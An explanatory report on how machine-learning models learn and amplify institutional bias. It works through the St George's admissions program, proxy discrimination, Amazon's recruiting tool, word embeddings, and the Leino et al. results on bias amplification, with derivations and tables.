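# How machine-learning models learn, enlarge and lend authority to institutional bias

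## What it means for a model to be systematically biased

A machine-learning model is a program that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, courts to estimate who will be rearrested within a year or two, and employers to sort job applications. The past cases usually come from an institution's own records. If the institution treated some group unfairly, its records contain the results, and a model may pick them up. This problem is usually called algorithmic bias. One of the earliest documented cases, at a London medical school, predates most of the technology people now associate with the term.

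In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to take over the first reading of applications. The school had about 2,000 applicants a year according to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial by Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson in the British Medical Journal, or 2,500 according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. It interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to roughly 70% of those interviewed, so most rejections happened at the first reading. Franglen mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's grades. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

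The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered this in November 1986 when he saw an administrator processing applications. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking the administrator to enter the same applicant first as male and Caucasian, which gave a score of 19, and then as female and non-Caucasian, which gave 37. Lower scores were better, so the first version would get an interview and the second would be rejected. The Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's race discrimination law, later found the weights behind such scores. According to IEEE Spectrum, a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score, and being a woman added three on average. Together these make 18, the same as the gap Collier saw.

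Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission, which published its findings on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). The Commission estimated that as many as 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. That is 3% of the 2,000 applicants, but equal to 12% of the roughly 500 people the school interviewed each year. The school scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had earlier turned down.

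Lowry and Macpherson held that the program only passed on the selectors' bias and added none of its own. The high correlation between the program and the panel makes this plausible but doesn't quite establish it, because a correlation across all applicants doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements fell evenly on everyone or mostly on one group.

### What a trained model does

Franglen did by hand what a learning algorithm now does automatically. The school's old files can be treated as a table with one row per applicant. The features are the columns the model may use, such as exam grades, surname and place of birth. The label is the recorded outcome the model has to predict, in this case whether the selectors called the applicant to interview. Surname is also a proxy, a feature that carries information about group membership without recording it directly.

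Training is a search for the model with the lowest average error on the past records. Write x for an applicant's features, y for the label and h(x) for a candidate model's prediction. A loss function ℓ gives a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. With n records, training looks for the h that makes this quantity as small as possible:

(ℓ(y₁, h(x₁)) + ℓ(y₂, h(x₂)) + … + ℓ(yₙ, h(xₙ))) / n

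Every record has the same weight in this average, and predictions are judged only by how well they match the labels. Training on St George's files would therefore penalise a model for recommending an applicant whom the selectors had rejected out of prejudice.

Most models produce a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, and somebody must choose the threshold above which the answer is yes. A common default is 0.5, but Columbia University's lecture slides *Classification objectives* derive the threshold from how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. Suppose a wrong yes carries a loss of c and a wrong no a loss of 1 − c. For an applicant whose probability of being suitable is p, saying yes has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c, and saying no has an expected loss of p × (1 − c). Yes has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than c. A school that thinks missing a good candidate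 is three times as bad as wasting an interview should set c at 0.25 and interview everybody who scores above that. This number depends on what the school cares about and can't be worked out from the applicants' records.

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in the data. Calibration means that scores match how often the outcome occurs, so about 70% of people with a score of 70% have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the stricter version that the philosopher Brian Hedden defends, in which this must hold within each group. Suppose 100 applicants get a score of 70%, of whom 60 have European names and 40 do not. If the selectors called 42 of the first group and 28 of the second, they called 70% of each, and the score meets the stricter version. If they called 48 and 22, the score still matches the overall rate of 70%, but they called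 80% of the first group and 55% of the second.

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses a closely related condition called sufficiency, which means that once you know the score, knowing the group gives you no more information about the label. In symbols, P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S), where Y is the label, S is the score and A is the group.

Both conditions compare the score with the label, whatever the label records. So a model that predicts the St George's selectors' decisions could satisfy both perfectly and still reproduce their prejudice. A score of 70% would mean a 70% chance that the selectors would have said yes.

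### Three meanings of "bias"

The encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) defines the term as covering performance or outcomes that are prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate or otherwise disparate. This reflects how people use the word, but "unjust" and "inaccurate" are different complaints, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy, 2024) criticises the research literature for shifting between statistical and other notions of bias. The most useful starting point is probably the neutral definition that *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) adopts: bias is a systematic deviation from some standard, which then has to be specified.

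In statistics, bias is systematic error, which leans the same way each time and so does not average out with more data. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes a hypothetical survey whose organisers pin the sign-up sheet near the top of a notice board. Tall people sign up, so the average height in the sample is too high. Recruiting more people with the same sheet would not correct the error.

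A claim that a model is systematically biased needs to state the standard used to judge it. Fazelpour and Danks call a model's predictions statistically biased if they depart from the data already observed. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, look for a mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is. A program that copied the St George's panel exactly would predict the panel's decisions without error, but it could be badly wrong about which women and which applicants with non-European names would make good doctors.

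In law and ethics, bias is wrongful disadvantage. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes discrimination as treatment that systematically disadvantages one social group relative to others. The Race Relations Act 1976, which applied to St George's, covered both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of their race, and adding 15 points for a name is very close to a pure case. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. The textbook's example is an employer who asks for an accounting credential that some groups hold more often than others. Whether that requirement is justified depends largely on whether the job needs the credential.

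Institutional discrimination occurs when an organisation's ordinary rules and practices disadvantage a group, whether or not anyone intends it. St George's also had plenty of this. Many staff who took part in selection did not know what the program contained, and those who did know failed to report it. By Collier's account, a senior committee reviewed the program before its adoption and saw nothing wrong, and when a junior administrator complained in 1984, his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Collier thinks that many of his colleagues were racist and sexist. But once the program was running, the refusals continued every year regardless of how anyone felt about the applicants.

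St George's combined all the meanings, at least if the aim was to find good doctors, which makes it a slightly misleading example. They often come apart:

- A model that predicts every student's exam mark five points too high is statistically biased. If a university only uses the ranking, nobody loses a place.
- Mitchell and colleagues ask what would follow if we could measure crime perfectly. The data would be free of statistical bias, yet they would still reflect objectionable social structures, including decisions about what counts as a crime.
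- Suppose minority students face extra difficulties in their first year at a university, and a model correctly predicts their lower first-year grades. Fazelpour and Danks point out that using such predictions for admissions could harm these students, while using the same code to assign extra support could help them. The predictions are equally accurate in both cases, and the disadvantage comes from the university's practice.
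- A hiring manager who rejects applicants out of racial hostility, against the firm's own rules and habits, discriminates wrongfully. The discrimination is not institutional, and a model that has never seen this manager's decisions may show no trace of it.

An organisation can disadvantage a group without predicting anything. In 2020, as Stinson recounts, school boards in the Toronto area assigned online pupils to virtual classes in alphabetical order and were then slow to hire enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Stinson argues that this was racial discrimination, though it is hard to say whether the boards should have foreseen it.

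### Size imbalance and outcome imbalance

The phrase "biased data" can also refer to two kinds of imbalance. Size imbalance means one group supplies far fewer training examples than another. Outcome imbalance means the recorded outcomes differ between groups, so group membership helps predict the label. The invented records below show each imbalance alone, then both together. Every set has 1,000 applicants and 300 interviews.

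| Set of records | Group | Applicants | Called to interview | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size imbalance only | X | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| | Y | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Outcome imbalance only | X | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| | Y | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Both | X | 900 | 288 | 32% |
| | Y | 100 | 12 | 12% |

When the only imbalance is in group size, an applicant's group does not predict the chance of an interview. But training minimises average error, and group Y's error rate has only a tenth of the weight in that average. A model that is wrong about 10% of X and 30% of Y has an average error of 12%, which is lower than that of a model that is wrong about 13% of each. Stinson argues more generally that maximising average accuracy tends to favour whatever works for the majority. More records from group Y would help in this case, because they would give its errors more weight and the model more to learn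 from.

When only the outcomes are imbalanced, group Y has as many records as group X, but its label is "yes" half as often. Knowing the group now improves the predictions. If a model gives everyone a 30% chance, its average squared error is 0.21. If it gives X 40% and Y 20%, the error falls to 0.20, so training leads to the second model, even though the gain is tiny. Doubling the number of records would not change this if the same selectors kept making the same choices.

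The statistician Thomas Lumley applied this distinction to St George's. A selection model should estimate the probability of acceptance, and Lumley (2018) notes that human bias affects this probability but the overall proportions of the groups don't. Lumley is right about the quantity to be estimated, but an estimate from 100 records will still be less precise than one from 900.

The same distinction helps to explain how St George's could look better than its rivals. Twelve percent of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. But a base rate requires the number of applicants from each group, which nobody had because the national application form did not record race. The intake also hid what happened at the first reading, because many non-Caucasian students had got the grades and entered by another route. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, reports that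 37% of non-Caucasian entrants had come in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill remaining places after exam results are out, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants.

A gap in base rates also doesn't show what caused it. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, a study of 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990, found that minority applicants were less likely to be accepted, partly because they had weaker qualifications and applied later. After the researchers adjusted for these and some other differences, minority applicants were still 1.46 times less likely to be accepted (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74). Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which the researchers took as a sign of direct discrimination. A model trained on the raw outcomes would have learned the combined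 effect of qualifications, timing and possible discrimination as a single pattern.

### Four views of where the bias comes from

Researchers disagree about the main source of bias in models like these. Some think it is the data, because the institution discriminated and the model repeats what its records contain. Others think the learning process adds bias of its own, so that predictions can differ between groups by more than the labels did. A third group argues that many disparities are accurate predictions about an unequal world, and that an algorithm may well be less biased than the people it replaces. Some critics focus on the institution, which decides what to predict and can use the score to justify what it already does.

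## The view that the model repeats the discrimination in its data

The old programming saying "garbage in, garbage out" means that a program's results are only as good as its data. The law professor Sandra Mayson adapted it in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) to the algorithms that courts use to estimate who will be rearrested. On this view, an algorithm can repeat an institution's discrimination just by fitting the institution's records well.

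### How discrimination gets into the records

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, worked this idea out for American employment law. They had already put it in plainer language for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces that law, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). They list several points at which discrimination can enter:

- An employer who wants to find "good" employees must first turn "good" into something measurable. There are usually many ways to do this, and some will hurt a protected group more than others.
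- The past decisions may be prejudiced. If managers kept rejecting graduates of women's colleges, or underrated disabled workers who did the job as well as anyone, the computer takes those judgments as the truth.
- The records may contain too few people from some group, perhaps because the employer turned them away. (This can occasionally work in the group's favour: if only its most outstanding members got in, their results will look unusually good.)
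- The features may be too coarse. Employers give a lot of weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, and so overlook capable people who went somewhere else. Finer details exist, but they cost money to collect.
- A useful feature may also be a proxy. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that distance from home to work was one of the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are segregated, distance can also indicate race. Evolv left it out, but other companies used it.
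- An employer could search for obscure proxies on purpose, to hide deliberate discrimination. Barocas and Selbst worry less about this, since intentional discrimination is already hard to prove and few employers would need the disguise.

Prejudiced decisions and missing people are faults in the data, and better records would fix them. Commuting distance is harder to deal with because it did predict who would quit. Barocas and Selbst call models with this problem "too good" and note that they are hard to challenge under a law that tests whether a selection method is job-related.

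### Why training does not discard prejudice as noise

Learning algorithms are supposed to ignore random quirks in their data, but prejudice isn't random, so they can't be expected to ignore it. Suppose assessors score 100 applicants, half of them from group G, and the two groups are equally skilled. Each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, because assessors get tired or disagree about what they are reading. Applicants from G also lose 1 point each because of prejudice.

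More data makes the prejudice easier to learn, because the lost point is a systematic error and stays in the group's average after the random errors have mostly cancelled out. With n applicants split evenly and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 2σ/√n. If σ is 3 points, the standard error for 100 applicants is 0.6 points, and a gap of 1 point could easily be luck. For 10,000 applicants it is 0.06 points, and luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

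The selectors don't all have to be prejudiced, or equally so. If half of them took off 2 points and the others took off nothing, the average loss would still be 1 point.

Engineers normally check for false patterns by holding back some records and testing the model on them. This catches flukes, which don't recur in new records. But the held-back records come from the same selectors, so they also have the point deducted from one group. A model that measures skill perfectly and treats both groups alike has an average squared error of 9.5 on the test, of which 9 comes from the random errors and 0.5 from not deducting the point from half the applicants. The same model with the point deducted has an error of 9. An engineer who picks the model with the lower test error will therefore pick the prejudiced one, with no sign of a problem in the test results.

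### Why leaving out the group is not enough

According to *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022), few researchers favour blindness, the remedy of deleting the column that records group membership, because an algorithm can in effect recreate that column from the others.

Linear regression, which predicts a score by adding up features multiplied by fixed weights (coefficients), shows how much of the prejudice survives. Keep the same selectors, so that past scores follow this rule, where G is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else:

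score = skill − 1 × G + random error

The model gets each applicant's skill but not whether they belong to G. It also gets a feature Z, which could be a postcode or a hobby. Z has nothing to do with skill, but 90% of people in G have it, and only 10% of other people do.

1. Among applicants with Z, 90% belong to G, so selectors took an average of 0.9 points off their scores. Among applicants without Z, 10% belong to G, and the average loss was 0.1 points.
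2. The difference is 0.8 points, and skill can't explain any of it. The regression therefore gives Z a coefficient of −0.8. (The formula is −Cov(G, Z) / Var(Z), which is −0.20 / 0.25.)
3. When the model scores new applicants, 90% of G lose 0.8 points, an average of 0.72. Ten percent of the others lose 0.8 points, an average of 0.08.
4. The gap between the groups is now 0.64 points, so 64% of the original prejudice survives in a model that has no information about who belongs to G except Z.

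The burden also shifts a little. Members of G who lack Z avoid the deduction, while some people outside G who have Z receive it because of a prejudice that had nothing to do with them.

More proxies make this worse. Someone with one such feature has a 90% chance of belonging to G, and someone with two has a 99% chance if the exceptions to each feature are unrelated. The share of the gap that remains equals the R² from a regression of G on all the proxies, which is the share of the variation in G that they jointly explain. Adding a feature never reduces it.

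| Proxies, each matching G 90% of the time | Coefficient on each | Share of the gap that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | 64% |
| 2 | −0.49 | 78% |
| 3 | −0.35 | 84% |
| 10 | −0.12 | 95% |

As the model gains proxies, the coefficients shrink but their total effect grows, so someone who inspects them one at a time could conclude that the model with ten proxies is the least harmful. Weak proxies also have a large combined effect. Ten features that each match G only 70% of the time together preserve 66% of the gap, slightly more than the single strong proxy does. Adding a second feature that duplicates the first does not preserve any more of the gap.

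*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law-journal article, gives a realistic example. US law forbids banks from refusing a loan because of marital status, but a bank's model might use changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. These features predict default only because divorced people default more often in the bank's data. Prince and Schwarcz (2023) reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for cases like this, in which a neutral-looking practice is useful to a firm at least partly because it disadvantages the protected group. They stress that the firm may not know why the practice works, only that it gets good results.

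One could delete the proxies too, but it's hard to know where to stop. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, says there is no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation must be before it is worrying. Deleting information can also disadvantage Black defendants. Mayson used to be a public defender in New Orleans, where police routinely arrested Black men for trivial things and rarely arrested white men. Three past arrests were therefore a much weaker sign of risk for a Black defendant than for a white one. A model without access to race would treat the two records as equally bad, and so overstate the Black man's risk relative to the white man's. Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, concludes that regulators should stop trying to block information and instead have developers alter the training data.

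### Amazon's recruiting tool

A well-known case from the 2010s shows how hard proxies are to remove, though it is less clear than people tend to assume. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that a team at Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. It built 500 models for different jobs and places, covering about 50,000 terms from past résumés.

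By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Amazon edited the programs to neutralise the terms it knew about, but couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't rely on others. The table above suggests that this concern was justified, since the models had 50,000 terms available.

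Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 because the tool was biased, often recommended unqualified people, and gave results that were close to random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Dastin's account relies on five anonymous sources and doesn't say exactly what the models had to predict. The prediction target matters because a shortage of women's résumés would not by itself lead a model to treat the word "women's" as a bad sign. Either the recorded outcomes were worse for women, or the models were in effect measuring how closely an applicant resembled a mostly male pool. Both explanations fit "bias in, bias out", but only the first would show that Amazon's past decisions disadvantaged women.

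### Word embeddings

Research on word embeddings gave clearer evidence, and it involved no hiring decisions. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* explains that an embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, typically 300, which are the coordinates of a point. Words with similar meanings end up close together. GloVe, a popular method at the time, counts how often each pair of words occurs near each other. It then adjusts the points to reproduce the logarithms of those counts as closely as possible, without anyone labelling anything as good or bad.

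In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) tested whether embeddings trained on web text contained the associations that psychologists had found in people. They scored each name by taking its average similarity to pleasant words such as "love" and subtracting its average similarity to unpleasant words such as "filth". They then divided the difference between the average scores of two sets of names by the standard deviation of all the scores, which gives a result of at most 2.

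Their preprint, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), reports an effect size of 1.50 for flowers compared with insects, a harmless association they included to check the method. For European American names compared with African American names, it was 1.41. They also tested names from an experiment in which economists sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and résumés with European American names got 50% more interview offers. For these names, the effect size was 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words.

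The numbers describe variation between words, not between people, so they aren't comparable to the psychologists' figures. Treating pleasantness as a stand-in for an interview offer was an assumption. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, a 2024 work on measuring such associations, cites a later proof that the test systematically overestimates bias. Still, it is hard to see where the difference between the names could have come from except the text. The preprint goes further and defines bias as "the regularities discovered", which would make bias the expected result of learning from any human data.

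### LeCun's version and Mayson's

Researchers argued publicly over this view in June 2020, in a Twitter exchange documented by The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. A program called PULSE, which turns blurry photographs into sharp faces, had turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He added that the developers had used a set of mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that the harms of these systems can't be reduced to biased datasets.

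LeCun argued that data is the main source of bias in modern networks because they learn features from raw data. In older systems, people designed the features by hand and could build their own assumptions into them. He denied having said that data was the only source, and listed the features, the model's architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system as other causes. So the disagreement was mostly about how much the other causes matter.

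LeCun proposed showing the network equal numbers of each category during training, which is a remedy for size imbalance. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) separates selection bias, where the people in the data differ from those the model will serve, from label bias, where the recorded outcomes are wrong for some group. Equal numbers can help with selection bias but do not correct prejudiced labels. In the regression example, G already makes up half the applicants, and the model still learns the penalty. Even for PULSE, the remedy may have been incomplete. According to The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room*, accuracy with respect to race still ranged from 79% to 90% when the developers used a more diverse dataset.

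Mayson's version is more pessimistic. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past, and thinks the crucial choice is which event to predict. Most tools that claim to predict crime predict arrest. In the 2017 US national data, arrests cleared only 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences. Black and white people used marijuana at about the same rate, but police arrested Black people for it far more often. Mayson calls it distortion when arrests misrepresent crime in this way. Her remedy is to predict something else or, if that isn't possible, not to predict at all.

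But a disparity can also reflect a real difference in how often the predicted event occurs, which Mayson attributes to segregation and deprivation, and accurate records would show that difference too. Forcing the predictions to be equal can make them less accurate. In one study she describes, a model adjusted this way missed 92% of the later violent-crime arrests of white juveniles and 98% of those of Black juveniles. She doesn't think going back to human judgment would help either, since a judge also predicts from the past, only less precisely. She would rather change what courts do with the prediction, for example by offering support to people at high risk where possible.

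### What cleaner data should do

If the data is the source of the bias, correcting the data should remove the disparity. In the regression example, restoring the missing point to every past applicant from G and retraining the model reduces the coefficient on Z to zero and closes the gap. If the groups differ in skill, only that difference should remain.

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) developed a way to test part of this in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. They define a document's contribution to bias as the bias of an embedding trained on all the documents minus the bias of one trained without that document. Retraining for every document would take far too long, so they estimate the difference mathematically. On a simplified Wikipedia and two decades of New York Times articles, their estimates of how removing text would change the bias were very accurate.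 This is good evidence that the associations come from identifiable text. Whether to delete that text is a separate question. Narayanan, quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, would rather keep the biases as part of the language and decide explicitly which ones a system may act on.

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which about 400 machine-learning engineers built programs to predict people's results on a maths test from biographical details. One group got data with realistic gaps in who was included, and another got data without those gaps. Two more groups got the data with gaps and a reminder about bias, and one of these also got a short guide to correcting bias. After checking 8.2 million predictions, Cowgill and colleagues concluded that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. They found no evidence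 that women, minority engineers or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs.

This seems to support LeCun more than it supports "bias in, bias out" as a whole. A third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it, so the data's direct effect was smaller than the headline result. More importantly, the flaw was in who the data included, and the labels were scores on a standardised test. To test directly for prejudiced records, researchers would correct the labels, keep the same people and training method, and check whether any unexplained gap remains.

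## The view that training adds bias: how a model exaggerates a group difference

Some researchers think models become more biased than their data, in which case cleaner data may not be enough. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) rejects the common reply that models merely mirror their training data, because studies typically find larger effects in the output than in that data. This differs from "bias in, bias out", which suggests that a model will be about as unequal as its data. In the regression example, the model reproduced 64% of the selectors' prejudice, and a perfect proxy would have raised that to no more than 100%.

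A model can exaggerate a group difference even when its training has no fault. The regression predicted a score, but institutions often want a yes or a no, and the most accurate yes-or-no guesses can be much more one-sided than the records.

### Why the best guess exaggerates

Suppose selectors called 75% of applicants from group A and 25% from group B to interview, and a model must predict these decisions from group membership alone. If it predicts an interview for everyone in A, it is right 75% of the time. If it predicts an interview for a random 75% of A, it matches the selectors' rate but is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The most accurate model therefore predicts interviews for all of A and none of B, which widens the gap from 50 percentage points to 100.

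Other features change the prediction only if they outweigh the base rate. Based on group alone, the odds that the selectors called an applicant from A are 3 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the strength of the evidence from the other features, so the model predicts a rejection only when those features are more than three times as common among people the selectors rejected as among people they called. Weak features rarely provide evidence that strong.

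Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how large the effect is. They define the bias amplification of a classifier h as

B(h) = E[h(x) − y]

Here h(x) is the model's prediction for someone with features x, and y is that person's true label. Both are 1 for yes and 0 for no. E means the average over the population, so B is the share of people who get a yes from the model minus the share whose label is yes. In the paper's terms, a training method has systematic bias if its B does not average to zero over many training samples.

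Their Proposition 1 gives B for the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the most accurate guess the features allow. It assumes that the features are independent within each class, and follow bell curves with the same spread in both classes:

B(h\*) = 1 − p\* − (1 − p\*) × Φ(β + D/2) − p\* × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −log(p\* / (1 − p\*)) / D

- h\* is the Bayes-optimal classifier.
- p\* is the base rate, the share of people whose label is 1. The paper takes 1 to be the commoner label, so p\* is at least one half.
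- D is the separation between the classes. If the only feature is a test score, D = 1 means that people with a yes label score one standard deviation higher on average. With several features, D is the square root of the sum of their squared separations. (Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance.)
- Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5.
- β shows how far the base rate shifts the decision. It is zero when the two labels are equally common, and moves away from zero as the base rate becomes more lopsided or the features become weaker.

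Φ(β + D/2) is the share of people with label 0 who correctly get a no, and Φ(β − D/2) is the share of people with label 1 who wrongly get a no. The formula subtracts both kinds of no from 1 to get the share of yeses, then subtracts the base rate.

Leino and colleagues considered a single population. For two groups, *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of students who are learning English, defines amplification as the gap in the model's predictions minus the gap in the data. A model that has group membership as an input can treat A and B as separate populations, so the single-population formula applies to each. The figures below are this report's own calculations, assuming that A and B are the same size and have the same D. The selectors' gap is 50 points in every row.

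| Separation D | Yes in group A | Yes in group B | Gap if the model knows the group | Gap if it has no information about the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 21.4% | 57 points | 34 points |
| 1 | 89.0% | 11.0% | 78 points | 19 points |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 98 points | 10 points |

With a separation of 0.5, the model's predictions depend almost entirely on an applicant's group. The errors also differ greatly between the groups. With a separation of 1, the model wrongly predicts a call for 18% of group A and wrongly predicts no call for 4% of it, and in group B these figures are reversed. Among applicants whom the selectors called, the model predicts a call for about 95% of those from A and 27% of those from B.

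The last column shows that exaggeration depends on information about the group. Without that information the gap shrinks, for a reason Yeste and Rosso (2026) explain in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*. If a classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups, the expected gap in its output is the true gap multiplied by the difference between its true positive rate and its false positive rate. In their example, a value such as security appears in 14% of sentences from party manifestos and 6% of sentences from the news. A classifier that finds half of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other sentences reports 11.3% and 7.7%, which reduces the gap from 8 points to 3.6.

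Even if the group column is deleted, a proxy can restore the exaggeration. If the model is given a feature that matches the group 90% of the time and is otherwise uninformative, the gap at a separation of 1 is 57.5 points, still larger than the selectors' own. This fits the results of an experiment with image classifiers in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022), where amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the thing the model had to predict.

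Leino and colleagues checked the proposition on four real datasets that roughly fit its assumptions. In diabetes data, with a base rate of 66% and a separation of 1.15, they measured an amplification of 0.08, and the formula gives about 0.09. In drug-consumption data, with a base rate of 78% and a separation of 0.86, they measured 0.12, and the formula gives about 0.16. The agreement is decent, though they chose the datasets partly because this kind of classifier worked well on them.

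They call this amplification unavoidable because any other rule would make more mistakes. That is true only for a given set of features, and only if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. With a separation of 4, the gap in the example would be 50.4 points, almost the same as the selectors'. An institution that finds its model exaggerating a group difference could therefore look for better information about individuals.

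### Too much weight on weak features

When the two labels are equally common, β and B are both zero. The best possible classifier then has no bias, so any bias in a trained model must come from the training. Leino and colleagues used this case to look for avoidable amplification.

They trained a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. They used stochastic gradient descent, which processes a few examples at a time and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. Most neural networks learn through some version of this method.

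In the artificial data, half the examples belonged to each class. One strong feature pointed towards class 1, meaning that its average was higher there, and another pointed towards class 0. All the other features pointed towards class 1 but were weak, because they varied so much within each class that the difference in averages was little help in telling the classes apart. The ideal weight for a feature is the difference in averages divided by the variance, so these noisy features should get small weights.

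The researchers trained models on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and averaged the results over 100 runs:

- The weak features got too much weight, and the excess shrank as the training data grew.
- The more weak features there were, the more often the models predicted class 1, even though the classes were balanced.
- The imbalance in the number of features did not cause bias unless the features were also weak enough. With more data, they had to be weaker still.

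Giving one weak feature slightly too much weight has little effect, but the errors add up when hundreds of such features favor the same prediction. A hiring model might have many such features if thousands of résumé terms were each slightly more common among men. We can't tell from Dastin's report whether this happened at Amazon.

To check whether the training method was responsible, Leino and colleagues kept the data the same and changed the algorithm. Linear models trained with stochastic gradient descent all had nearly the same bias, whichever loss function they used. Logistic regression trained with a different method, L-BFGS, had less bias, and in fewer settings. A support vector machine, another linear classifier, had little bias when trained with its own specialised method but the usual amount when trained with gradient descent. Since the data had not changed, this is good evidence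 that training adds bias.

But gradient descent is probably not the whole cause. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) shows that even the exact best fit to the training data seriously overestimates the size of effects when there are many features relative to the number of examples. In both cases, the problem seems to be too little data for the number of features, which some training methods handle worse than others.

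Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) reach a related conclusion in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, but they define amplification differently. In their definition, it occurs when a single model trained on both groups has a larger gap in error rates between them than separate models trained on each group. In their mathematical model, this can happen even when the groups are the same size. They also find that there may be an ideal training time, or an ideal penalty on large weights, that avoids amplification. An engineer who chooses these settings for overall accuracy might miss the ideal values.

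### Removing the weak features

If weak features cause the excess, removing them should reduce the bias without making the model less accurate. Leino and colleagues tried two ways of removing them. Feature parity removes features that point towards the majority class until each class has the same number. The "experts" method keeps only the features that push predictions most strongly in each direction and sets the other weights to zero. The number of features kept is the one that minimises bias without lowering accuracy on the training data.

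The experts method usually worked better. These are some of the results on test data, where bias is the amplification B in percentage points:

| Dataset | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 47.3 | 10.0 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Smokers | 47.4 | 8.0 | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| Glioma | 17.4 | 12.2 | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Colon | 23.1 | 22.6 | 58.5% | 58.7% |
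| CelebA | 7.7 | 0.2 | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Artificial data | 24.1 | 23.6 | 74.9% | 74.8% |

CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, and the model was a deep network that predicted whether people had labelled a face as attractive. Leino and colleagues treated the network's last layer as a linear model and removed features from it. The method's success is somewhat surprising, because they had developed the theory for much simpler models.

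The results show that some bias is avoidable, because removing it made most of these models more accurate. They are weaker evidence about the cause. The method barely helped on the artificial data, which the researchers had built to have this problem. L1 regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the bias on that data to 5.7 points but lowered accuracy to 71.4%. In the prostate data, only 44.4% of the features pointed towards the majority class, so a surplus of such features can't explain the original bias. That model also predicted the same class for nearly everyone, so almost any sensible repair would have improved it.

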